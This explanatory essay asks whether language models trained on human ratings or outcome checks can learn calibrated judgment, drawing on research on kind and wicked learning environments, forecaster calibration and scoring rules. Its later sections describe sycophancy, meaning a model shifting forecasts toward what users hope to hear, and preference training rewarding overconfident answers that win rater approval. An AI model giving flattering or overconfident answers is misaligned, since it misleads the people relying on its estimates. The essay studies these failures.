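# Can feedback-trained AI models acquire calibrated judgment in wicked learning environments?

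## What are kind and wicked learning environments, and what counts as calibrated judgment?

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which a person gains experience, namely what they observe, what they do about it, and what they later find out. The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided these environments into kind and wicked ones in 2001, and illustrated the wicked kind with a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells it. In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for identifying typhoid fever before symptoms appeared. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. He was always right, because he never washed his hands between patients and was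 giving them typhoid.

Every one of these forecasts came true, so the physician could not discover his mistake, and another ten years on the ward would only have made him more confident. The same worry now applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models on feedback from people who rate answers or from checks on whether an answer was right. Models readily produce judgments such as "this merger has a 70% chance of going through" or "this rash is probably harmless." Whether anyone should believe these judgments depends a good deal on the feedback used in training.

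### Feedback, and where the lesson applies

Hogarth's early definitions, in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), are based on feedback. An environment is kind when people receive timely and truthful feedback on their judgments, and wicked when feedback is absent or misleading. In a wicked environment, people come to trust responses they shouldn't. The education blog Learning Spy quotes two of Hogarth's examples in *is teaching a wicked game*. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether her forecast was right. An emergency room physician works in a wicked one. He also knows a great deal, but he has to decide fast.

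Feedback can mislead even when there is plenty of it. Hogarth traces this point to his 1978 work with Hillel Einhorn, which showed how people's own actions distort what they learn. For example, someone smiles at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and concludes that the acquaintance likes them, though the acquaintance might not have smiled unprompted. People also rarely learn how the options they didn't choose would have turned out.

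A definition based on feedback alone is incomplete, because people can get prompt, accurate feedback and still learn a lesson that fails where they later apply it. In 2015, Hogarth and his co-authors addressed this by dividing every inference into a learning setting, where people gather information, and a target setting, where they use it to predict or choose. An environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches and wicked when it doesn't.

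Their running example is a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. The test worked on past applicants, and the manager wants to know whether it will work on new ones. The two settings can compare in six ways:

| How the settings compare | Type | The hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | Kind | Test scores predict job performance perfectly |
| They match apart from random error | Kind | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
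| The learning setting lacks cases that the target setting contains | Wicked | The firm never hired low scorers, so the manager has never seen how they perform |
| The target setting lacks cases that the learning setting contained | Wicked | The local university lowers its admission standards, the strongest candidates disappear from the pool, and the manager doesn't notice |
| The settings overlap, but something systematic distorts the overlap | Wicked | The people hired get excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test for their good work |
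| The settings have nothing in common | Wicked | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance |

The typhoid physician's feedback was systematically distorted, because his touch changed the outcomes he was learning from. Feedback can also be missing cases. People who estimate a new business's chances from the businesses around them leave out the ones that folded. Fund companies drop their worst mutual funds, which makes the past returns of the remaining funds look better than what investors actually experienced. In an example of the "hot stove" effect, a manager tries a new process, gets a bad result at once, and abandons it, so he never collects the evidence that might have changed his mind.

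In Hogarth and colleagues' framework, systematic error makes a learning environment wicked, however hard or easy prediction is. They accept that people can predict worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. Random error tends to average out as cases accumulate, but systematic error stays. A manager who never hires low scorers can go on hiring for thirty years without learning anything about them. This matters for language models because a common remedy for a weak model is more data of the kind it already has, which doesn't remove systematic error.

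People don't usually look for a mismatch between the setting where they learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, attribute many errors of inference to an unspoken assumption that the two settings match. Even someone who suspects a mismatch may not be able to correct for it, because there is no clear rule for adjusting for observations they never made.

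Together, the two accounts define a kind learning environment as one where feedback is accurate and plentiful, and where the lessons hold in the situations where people will apply them. In a wicked learning environment, feedback is missing, late, selective or misleading, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. Environments can be kind or wicked to varying degrees.

Some writers on AI use "wicked" more broadly. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025), in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*, count shifting rules and novelty as marks of wickedness, and they argue that language models can't cope with such environments unless developers add separate memory systems. It is a position paper and reports no experiments. Change alone doesn't make an environment wicked in the sense used here. The seasons change, for example, but people learn the cycle from experience well enough to predict it.

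### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

A match between the two settings doesn't help if neither contains anything to learn. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions very quickly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment of high validity, meaning stable relationships between the cues a person could identify and what happens next. It also requires an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback.

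Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them in detail about particular incidents and found that they were using real cues, including some not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack such cues, because if public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it.

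Low validity differs from wickedness in that a low-validity environment offers little or nothing to learn, while a wicked one offers regularities that mislead the learner. In 2009, Kahneman and Klein judged that the cues available to human experts had close to zero validity for predicting the future value of individual stocks or making long-term political forecasts. When validity is that low, a sensible forecaster falls back on the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and does no damage.

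Uncertainty is a third property of an environment, and it is compatible with skill. Poker players sometimes lose hands they played perfectly, but Kahneman and Klein still class poker as a high-validity game because the best moves reliably raise the chance of winning and players get better at finding them.

Statistical methods often beat people where cues are weak, partly because they are better at detecting faint regularities and partly because they apply them with perfect consistency. So an algorithm may still be able to learn from an environment with too little validity for a human expert. But computing power gives no such protection against wickedness. An algorithm trained on the typhoid ward's records would have found that the physician's opinion was an excellent predictor, but it would have been as wrong as he was about why his predictions came true.

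Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is accurate. People feel sure when their information is consistent, and weak evidence is very consistent when it is redundant. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by how valid the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it, rather than by how confident the person feels. Researchers can ask the same questions about a language model, with the advantage that they can collect as many probability estimates from it as they want to score.

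### How to score a probability

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose it rains on 70% of days in some town, and Ana forecasts a 70% chance of rain every day of the year. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain. But they don't help someone choose between Tuesday and Wednesday for a picnic, since both days get the same forecast.

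Ben can tell that rain is more likely on some days than on others. On half the days he says 90%, and it rains on 90% of those. On the rest he says 50%, and it rains on half of those. He is as well calibrated as Ana, but he also has discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. His forecasts average 76% on days that turn out wet and 57% on days that stay dry, while Ana's average 70% on both.

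The Brier score captures the difference in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0, averaged over all the days. Lower is better. On a wet day Ana misses by 0.3, which squares to 0.09, and on a dry day she misses by 0.7, which squares to 0.49. Her score is therefore

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Ben scores 0.09 on his 90% days and 0.25 on his 50% days, or 0.17 overall. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, so neither forecaster could expect to gain by reporting a different one.

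Now add Cleo, who sorts the days exactly as Ben does but exaggerates. She says 100% where he says 90%, and 30% where he says 50%. Statisticians break the Brier score into parts that show what she is doing right and wrong:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration penalty

Uncertainty is how variable the weather is, which no forecaster can change. Resolution, which is closely related to discrimination, is the credit for separating days with different chances of rain. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between the probability the forecaster gave and how often it rained.

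| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 70%) | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben (90% or 50%) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Cleo (100% or 30%) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.195 |

Cleo beats Ana despite exaggerating, because she knows something about individual days. Expected calibration error (ECE) would reverse their order. It is the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, over groups of answers with similar confidence. Cleo is off by 10 percentage points on half the days and by 20 on the others, so her ECE is 15 points, while Ana's is zero. A model with a very low ECE might therefore be doing what Ana does.

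CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, notes that a forecast of the climate average has no sharpness, the tendency to predict extreme values, and that a forecasting system can have resolution even when its numbers are wrong, as Cleo's are. Cleo's fault is much easier to fix than Ana's. Someone with a record of Cleo's forecasts could read her 100% as 90% and her 30% as 50%, but Ana always gives the same number, so relabelling it wouldn't show which days will be wet.

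All of these scores depend on where the outcomes come from, and in a wicked environment the outcomes a person learns from can differ from the ones she has to forecast. Suppose that of every 100 companies founded in some industry, 60 fold and 40 survive, and that 30 of the survivors make a profit. An investor who sees only survivors learns that 75% of companies are profitable, and she forecasts 75% for each new one. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated for survivors, with a Brier score of 0.19. For new companies, only 30% of which will ever be profitable, they score 0.41. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The investor's experience has therefore made her forecasts worse than uninformed ones, and studying more survivors would not correct them.

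The typhoid physician's measured accuracy was even better. If he stated his forecasts of typhoid as certainties, his Brier score on them was zero, the best possible score.

### Four requirements for judgment

Good scores on familiar questions are therefore too weak a test of judgment. From here on, "judgment" means probability estimates that are calibrated, discriminate between cases, do not change to please the listener, and keep these properties on unfamiliar cases.

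The requirement about the listener is needed because people often reveal what they hope to hear when they ask a language model a question. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear. Ordinary scoring can miss this entirely. Ben might keep his score of 0.17 on neutrally worded questions and still tell a couple with an outdoor wedding on Saturday that it will probably stay dry, because they hope so. To detect this, a tester has to ask the same question twice, once with the hope stated and once without, and compare the forecasts.

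The requirement about unfamiliar cases restates the two-settings framework. The physician would have failed it, because his apparent skill would have disappeared on a ward where he didn't touch the patients. Human experts often fall short here too. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm among professionals. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The limits of a skill are hard to see, both for the person who has it and for those who rely on that person, and there is no obvious reason to expect a language model's limits to be easier to see.

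### Two ways to train on feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text, and developers then train it further to make it useful. Preference-based training steers it toward answers that people, or a model imitating people, rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers teach the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing the text. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters prefer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from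 its starting point. A statistical survey with the same title, by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the usual formula for the reward model. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' reward scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. In one of the survey's examples, the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the rater prefers "Cyril Ramaphosa", followed by advice to check recent sources, to "Jacob Zuma". The reward model learns only from that choice, which doesn't record whether the name or the advice decided it.

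Outcome-based training replaces the rater with a check. In an example from Lambert, the model has to add up the prime numbers below 20, and a short program awards 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 if it isn't. For computer code, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass. The model attempts each question several times, the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats, often many times over the same questions. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models that have had a great deal of outcome-based training usually get plenty of preference-based training as well. The method extends naturally to forecasting, where the check is whether the event took place. Liu and colleagues point out that outcome-based training works only where someone can verify the output objectively. A program can check a sum in a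 fraction of a second, but nobody can check a forecast of next year's inflation until the figures come out.

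## What do people learn when feedback is delayed, sparse or misleading?

Weather forecasters and doctors both get years of practice estimating probabilities at work. Forecasters' probabilities of rain come close to the observed frequencies, but doctors' probabilities of disease are often far too high. The two professions differ in how they find out whether they were right, not in ability or quality of training.

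### Rain and pneumonia

In the 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler tested whether working forecasters could accurately estimate their own uncertainty. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973) reported three experiments in forecast offices. For *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), they asked forecasters to give a range of temperatures and the probability that the day's high or low would fall inside it. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that forecasters gave reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite the best-known result, that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time.

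The usual contrast with forecasters is a 1981 study of doctors, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, reprinted 2009). Doctors at an outpatient clinic examined patients who might have pneumonia and estimated the probability that each had it. When they were 88% confident, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia, according to Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*. *Risk Intelligence*, quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, gives a figure of about 15% for estimates of 90%. In a chart of both professions in Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the forecasters' points lie almost exactly on the line where stated probability equals frequency, and most of the doctors' points lie well below it.

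Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found, however, that the doctors responded to differences in how informative each symptom's presence or absence was, and that they seemed to use base rates correctly. They were a more extreme version of Cleo in the rain example, who could tell wetter days from drier ones but exaggerated.

A rain forecaster makes a forecast every day and learns within 24 hours whether it rained, by the same definition each time. The forecast doesn't affect the weather. Doctors' feedback is much patchier. At one outpatient clinic, physicians relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order one for every patient who had it. They came to trust the signs that went with pneumonia among the patients they had X-rayed, which predicted the disease less accurately than the signs that went with it across all cases. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily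 Wicked* quotes Hogarth's observation that emergency room staff rarely see how a treatment turned out, because patients go home to their own doctors or move to another ward. A hospital could change this by sending the results back to the staff, which is why Commoncog treats wickedness as a feature of how feedback reaches the learner, not a fixed feature of medicine.

Some of the doctors' apparent overconfidence may come from how they interpret the question. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American practitioners four common primary care scenarios, and the practitioners overestimated the probability of disease both before and after a test result. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) suggests that they may have factored the harm of a missed diagnosis into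 their answers. Suppose a doctor considers missing a pneumonia nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't have it. She should then treat whenever the probability is above 10%, and if asked for the probability, she may give a number that reflects how strongly she favours treatment. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain why the practitioners' estimates were too high. Even if it is correct, the estimates could still mislead a patient who takes them literally.

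The size of the gap also depends on the definition of the disease. Doctors estimated the probability of pneumonia in 2,071 children before seeing an X-ray. Among the children they gave a probability above 75%, about 31% had definite pneumonia and about 53% had definite or probable pneumonia. The doctors were overconfident under both definitions.

Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. Between 2004 and 2006, The Weather Channel's rain forecasts were fairly well calibrated up to three days ahead and less reliable beyond that. The company also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, although it had enough feedback to know that this was the right forecast for some days. The fault was therefore in what it chose to publish.

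### Professions with and without expertise

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and sorted them by whether experienced people performed well. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| Experienced people perform well | Experienced people perform poorly | Both, depending on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

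Like Kahneman and Klein after him, Shanteau credited predictable outcomes, practice and good feedback. He also thought it helped if the thing being judged stayed the same, as grain does while an inspector examines it. Most of the occupations in the second column involve predicting what people will do, and in several of them, such as admissions and hiring, decision-makers rarely learn what happened to the people they turned away.

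Kahneman and Klein call mixed records like those in the third column "fractionated expertise." In one study, 56 pediatricians at different stages of training predicted the results of chest X-rays and throat cultures. The more experienced doctors predicted X-ray results with better calibration and discrimination, but showed no regular improvement on throat cultures.

Similarly, Larrick and Feiler point out that financial analysts can estimate what a company's stock is worth from two good cues, its earnings and the market's usual price for earnings, but can't predict how the stock's price will change. American football scouts are far better than novices at choosing college players, but they can't consistently beat other teams' scouts, who are just as good.

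Kahneman attributes overconfidence partly to uneven feedback. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts, he argues, get ample feedback on short-term tasks, which gives them good reason to feel confident. They then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback on their failures is late, rare and ambiguous. The professionals Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to answer questions outside their field. Klein and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error teach people where their skill ends.

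Confidence can also grow without any feedback. Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave a case study of a troubled young man, in four instalments, to 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates. After each instalment, they answered the same multiple-choice questions about him. After the first, they got 26% right, barely better than chance, and rated their confidence at 33%. Confidence rose with each instalment while accuracy hardly changed, and by the end more than 90% of the participants were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the undergraduates'.

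### Political forecasts

Political forecasting has most of the problems on Shanteau's list. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005. Kahneman and Klein report that these experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler call political pundits marginally better than novices. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and that experts tended to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

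Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' failure to the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to predict far ahead. They may be right, but the fact that experts did no better than novices doesn't prove it. The result would be the same if politics had learnable patterns but nobody had been in a position to learn them, and hardly any pundit had received a score for their forecasts before Tetlock.

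Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The questions were precise and most closed within a year, so forecasters received Brier scores while they could still remember their reasoning. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Working in teams also improved accuracy. The forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and training and teamwork together cut that to 1%. The most accurate forecasters became known as superforecasters.

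These trials show that people can learn to forecast politics over a few months. This doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein, who were pessimistic about much longer periods. The trials don't show how much scoring alone helped, because both trained and untrained forecasters received scores.

Other evidence also suggests that calibration can be taught. Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) compares it to physical fitness, and in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* the grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes dramatic improvements in a short time. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The trained subjects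 did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. People who become well calibrated on one subject may therefore still need feedback on the next.

### When a choice hides the evidence

In the examples so far, people mostly lacked feedback. Einhorn and Hogarth's 1978 analysis concerned people who get plenty of it, but whose own decisions determine which outcomes they see. The standard example is hiring.

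Suppose 70% of the applicants for a job would succeed without special help. The firm trains the people it hires, gives them good assignments and encourages them, and as a result half of those who would otherwise have failed succeed. If an employer picks applicants at random, about 70 of every 100 hires would have succeeded anyway, and the firm's help adds about 15 more. She sees about 85% of her hires succeed, and may well conclude that she is good at judging applicants.

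She would have trouble learning otherwise even if she kept careful records, as a comparison with two other employers shows:

| Employer | Would succeed without help | Rescued by the firm's help | Successes per 100 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks well | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Picks at random | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Picks badly | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The third employer would do better choosing at random, yet four out of five of the people he hires succeed. None of the three employers can tell from their own hires which row they are in. To find out, they would need to hire some applicants they wanted to reject, give them the same help, and compare the results.

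Scoring their forecasts wouldn't expose the problem. If the employer who picks at random gives each new hire an 85% chance of success, she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.13. Ben's score on rain was worse, at 0.17, even though he could tell which days were more likely to be rainy and she can't tell which applicants are more likely to succeed. She scores better only because success is so common at her firm.

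Choices can also hide evidence through the hot stove effect, which Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose 100 managers each try a new process. Each month it is equally likely to save or lose $10,000 compared with the old process, so on average the two are equally good. Managers who lose money in the first month drop the new process, and the rest keep using it.

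About 50 of the 100 managers lose money in the first month, stop using the process, and go on believing that it costs $10,000 a month. The other 50 start out too optimistic, but they keep using it, and as their results average out they eventually learn that it makes no difference. The 100 managers then believe, on average, that the process costs $5,000 a month. This average is too pessimistic because only the managers who started out too optimistic kept getting results that could correct them.

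Denrell and March used mathematical models to show that this bias can arise without any mistake in reasoning. A manager who quits may be acting sensibly, since a further trial could cost another $10,000. Larrick and Feiler give the more everyday example of a driver who always takes the same way home and so never learns how long the other roads take.

Feedback can also be cut off at some level. If a shop stocks 100 coats and demand is 80, the manager learns the exact demand from sales, but if demand is 120, the manager learns only that the coats sold out. If demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120, average demand is 100 and average sales are about 93. A manager who treats sales as demand will order too few coats, then sell out more often and see even less of the demand. In experiments by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people underestimated demand in this situation even when they had training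 in managing stock and incentives to be accurate.

### Accurate outcomes that teach little

Even complete and truthful outcomes can be hard to learn from when chance affects them. Psychologists have studied this with tasks in which a person predicts a number from several cues and then sees the correct number, which depends partly on the cues and partly on chance. Kenneth Hammond, David Summers and Donald Deane reported in 1973 that, among people who had been taught beforehand how the cues worked, those who saw the correct number after each prediction did worse than those who didn't.

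A simplified version with one cue shows how this could happen. Suppose the best prediction is twice the cue, and luck adds or subtracts up to 10. The cue is 30, so the learner correctly predicts 60, but the outcome is 70. She decides from this result that she should have multiplied by about 2.33, and she abandons the correct rule. When the next cue is 60, she predicts 140, but the best prediction is 120.

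Berndt Brehmer reviewed such experiments in a 1980 article, *In One Word: Not from Experience*. He argued that people look for rules that always work. When chance makes a good rule fail, they replace it, and after enough failures they may decide that there is no rule. They also look for cases that confirm what they already think. Experience contains the information they need, but they don't know how to extract it.

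Explanations of the task worked better than outcomes alone. Researchers could tell people how strongly each cue was related to the result, or show them how they had used the cues in their own predictions, so that they could compare the two. Stone and Opel found that feedback comparing people's stated probabilities with their results improved calibration, while information about the subject they were judging improved discrimination. Cleo needed the first kind of help, and Ana, who gave the same forecast for every day, needed the second.

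### Which failures would a model share?

Some of these failures come from the way people remember and reason, so a language model won't necessarily share them. Others come from the data, which would mislead any learner with no other information. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a person with perfect memory and flawless statistical reasoning would still go wrong.

| Failure | Would perfect memory and reasoning fix it? | What else would help |
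|---|---|---|
| Remembering a forecast as better than it was (hindsight bias) | Yes | A written record |
| Judging the same case differently on different days | Yes | A fixed rule |
| Dropping a good rule after an unlucky result | Yes | Averaging over many results |
| Growing more confident as uninformative details pile up | Yes | Scores for past confidence |
| Seeing results only for the people one selected | No | Trying some of the people one would reject |
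| Improving the outcome and crediting the choice | No | A comparison group that gets the same help |
| Giving up after one bad result | No | Further trials |
| Seeing sales but not unmet demand | Partly | A count of customers who left without a coat |
| Waiting years for an outcome | Partly | Questions that resolve sooner |

Simple formulas avoid some of the failures in the first four rows, which is good evidence that those failures are human ones. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighed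 the scores the same way every time. A later review covered 136 comparisons between formulas and human judges, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no clear difference.

A model can still pick up these failures from people. If developers train it on ratings from people who mistake confidence for accuracy, its flawless memory won't keep it from learning the same mistake. Better training could prevent the failures in the first group, but a given model may have any of them.

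The two rows marked "partly" fall between the two groups. Waiting harms people because they forget why they made a forecast, and a written record solves that. But nobody can score a ten-year forecast after one year, however good their records are, and by the time the outcome arrives the world may have changed enough to make the lesson obsolete. In the coat shop, good statistical reasoning would stop the manager from assuming that exactly 100 people wanted coats in a sold-out month. But he still couldn't tell whether 105 people or 300 had wanted them without a count of the customers who left without one, or a well-founded assumption about how demand varies.

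Language models learn from vastly more cases than any person sees, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't reveal the outcomes missing from the feedback. One employer has perhaps a hundred hires to learn from, while a model might have millions. After 100 hires, an employer who sees 85% succeed can be fairly sure only that the true rate is within about 7 percentage points of that. After a million hires, the margin shrinks to less than a tenth of a point, but she still learns nothing about the applicants she rejected.

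Lending has the same gap, even though Kahneman and Klein consider loan approval a clear success for algorithms, which are faster and fairer than loan officers. A bank learns whether applicants will repay only if it lends to them, so an algorithm trained on a million of its loans has no direct evidence of whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

A stronger version of the objection is that a model learns from many people who made different choices. If one firm rejects an applicant and another hires her, a learner with both firms' records can see an outcome that the first firm missed. Of the 100 managers in the hot stove example, 50 kept using the new process, and their results could correct the beliefs of the 50 who gave up. Larrick and Feiler point out that no single person could safely learn by trial and error which mushrooms are poisonous, but a society can, because different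 people eat different mushrooms and others notice what happens.

How much this helps depends on how much people's choices varied, and why. If every firm requires a degree, no firm's records show how applicants without one would have done. And if the firms that hire such applicants also give them more help, a comparison between firms will overstate how well those applicants would do without it. Larrick and Feiler's example of a group that failed to learn is doctors, who accepted bloodletting as an effective treatment for centuries. Many sick people recover whatever their doctor does, so doctors who bled nearly everyone saw many recoveries after bleeding. A model trained on all their case notes would have had the same recoveries in its data, with few unbled patients to compare them with. A controlled experiment provides that comparison by leaving some patients unbled, and if those patients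 are chosen at random, the two groups will otherwise differ only by chance.

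## Does training on human preferences reward judgment or approval?

Preference-based training gives a language model prompt feedback on its practice answers, which most pundits never get. A person compares two answers, often for only a few minutes, and picks the one they like better. Whether a model can learn judgment this way depends on how often people prefer the answer that shows better judgment.

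### From a rater's choice to a reward

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a merger will go through, and similar mergers go through 70% of the time. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A is calibrated because it gives the merger about a 70% chance, and it mentions that regulators may object. Answer B is overconfident because it calls the merger a near certainty, which readers take to mean 95%.

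Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs like this, usually with the formula described earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry formula. For reward scores r_A and r_B, it is:

P(a rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the raters' choices. If a share p of raters prefer B, the best-fitting lead for B is ln(p / (1 − p)), regardless of the merger's outcome. For example, a 65% preference gives B a lead of 0.62.

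The language model learns to write answers that score highly, so it is trained to win raters' approval at the time of rating. Approval matches the truth only as far as raters can check, and they can't check an answer about a merger that won't close for six months. Developers could wait to collect ratings until the consequences are known, but the standard method doesn't do this.

### How much checking is enough?

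Some raters can do better than go by the sound of an answer. One who looks up past mergers will find that three in ten fell through, and will usually mark B down. Suppose that raters who can't check prefer B 65% of the time, and that raters who can check prefer it only 20% of the time. If raters check a share c of the comparisons, the share that B wins is

0.65 × (1 − c) + 0.20 × c = 0.65 − 0.45c

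This falls to one half when c is one third, so the overconfident answer earns the higher reward unless raters check more than a third of the comparisons.

Training then magnifies whatever majority there is. The penalty for straying from the model's starting point has an adjustable strength, usually written β. If the model starts out writing A and B equally often, and training runs all the way to its optimum, the odds of B against A end up at e^(lead/β). With β at 0.1, the results look like this:

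| Comparisons that raters check | Raters who choose B | B's reward lead | How often the trained model writes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | +0.62 | Over 99% |
| One fifth | 56% | +0.24 | 92% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |
| All | 20% | −1.39 | Under 1% |

In the second row, 56% of raters prefer one answer, and the trained model gives that answer 92% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this "preference collapse" and blame it for much of the overconfidence that follows preference-based training. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the effect is usually milder than in the table. The same effect favours the truth once raters check half the comparisons, when the model almost stops writing B even though more than 40% of raters still prefer it.

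On mergers that go through 70% of the time, A's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21. The habit gives B a score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

The one-third threshold also assumes that the reward model treats all questions alike, but it may not. Suppose sums and merger forecasts are equally common, and raters check every sum but no forecasts. Raters have then checked half of all comparisons, which is above the threshold. But a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of question will reward careful answers to sums and overconfident forecasts about mergers. The trained model's calibration would be worst on merger forecasts, where feedback is weakest, and a test made up of sums wouldn't reveal the problem.

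### Calibration before and after

A language model is often well calibrated before training on human preferences begins. While it learns to predict the next word, its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so overconfidence raises the model's average penalty even when no reader would notice it. If a sentence continues one way 70% of the time, a model that gives that continuation a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has an average penalty of 0.93.

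OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provided the first well-known evidence that later training undoes this. It showed that the model was well calibrated before post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, but not afterwards. Other developers don't routinely publish such comparisons. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the reports included calibration results, though all nine gave results on dozens of tests.

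Outside researchers have to rely mostly on open models, whose internal probabilities they can read. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pre-trained and finished versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice exam questions. In their usual chat format, the finished models got about 5% more of the questions right. But their average ECE rose from 6 percentage points to 22, and their average Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23, so the added overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy. ECE rose from 7 points to 17 for the smaller Llama model and from 6 to 42 for the smaller Gemma model. Since that Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly, it must have been close to certain of nearly every answer.

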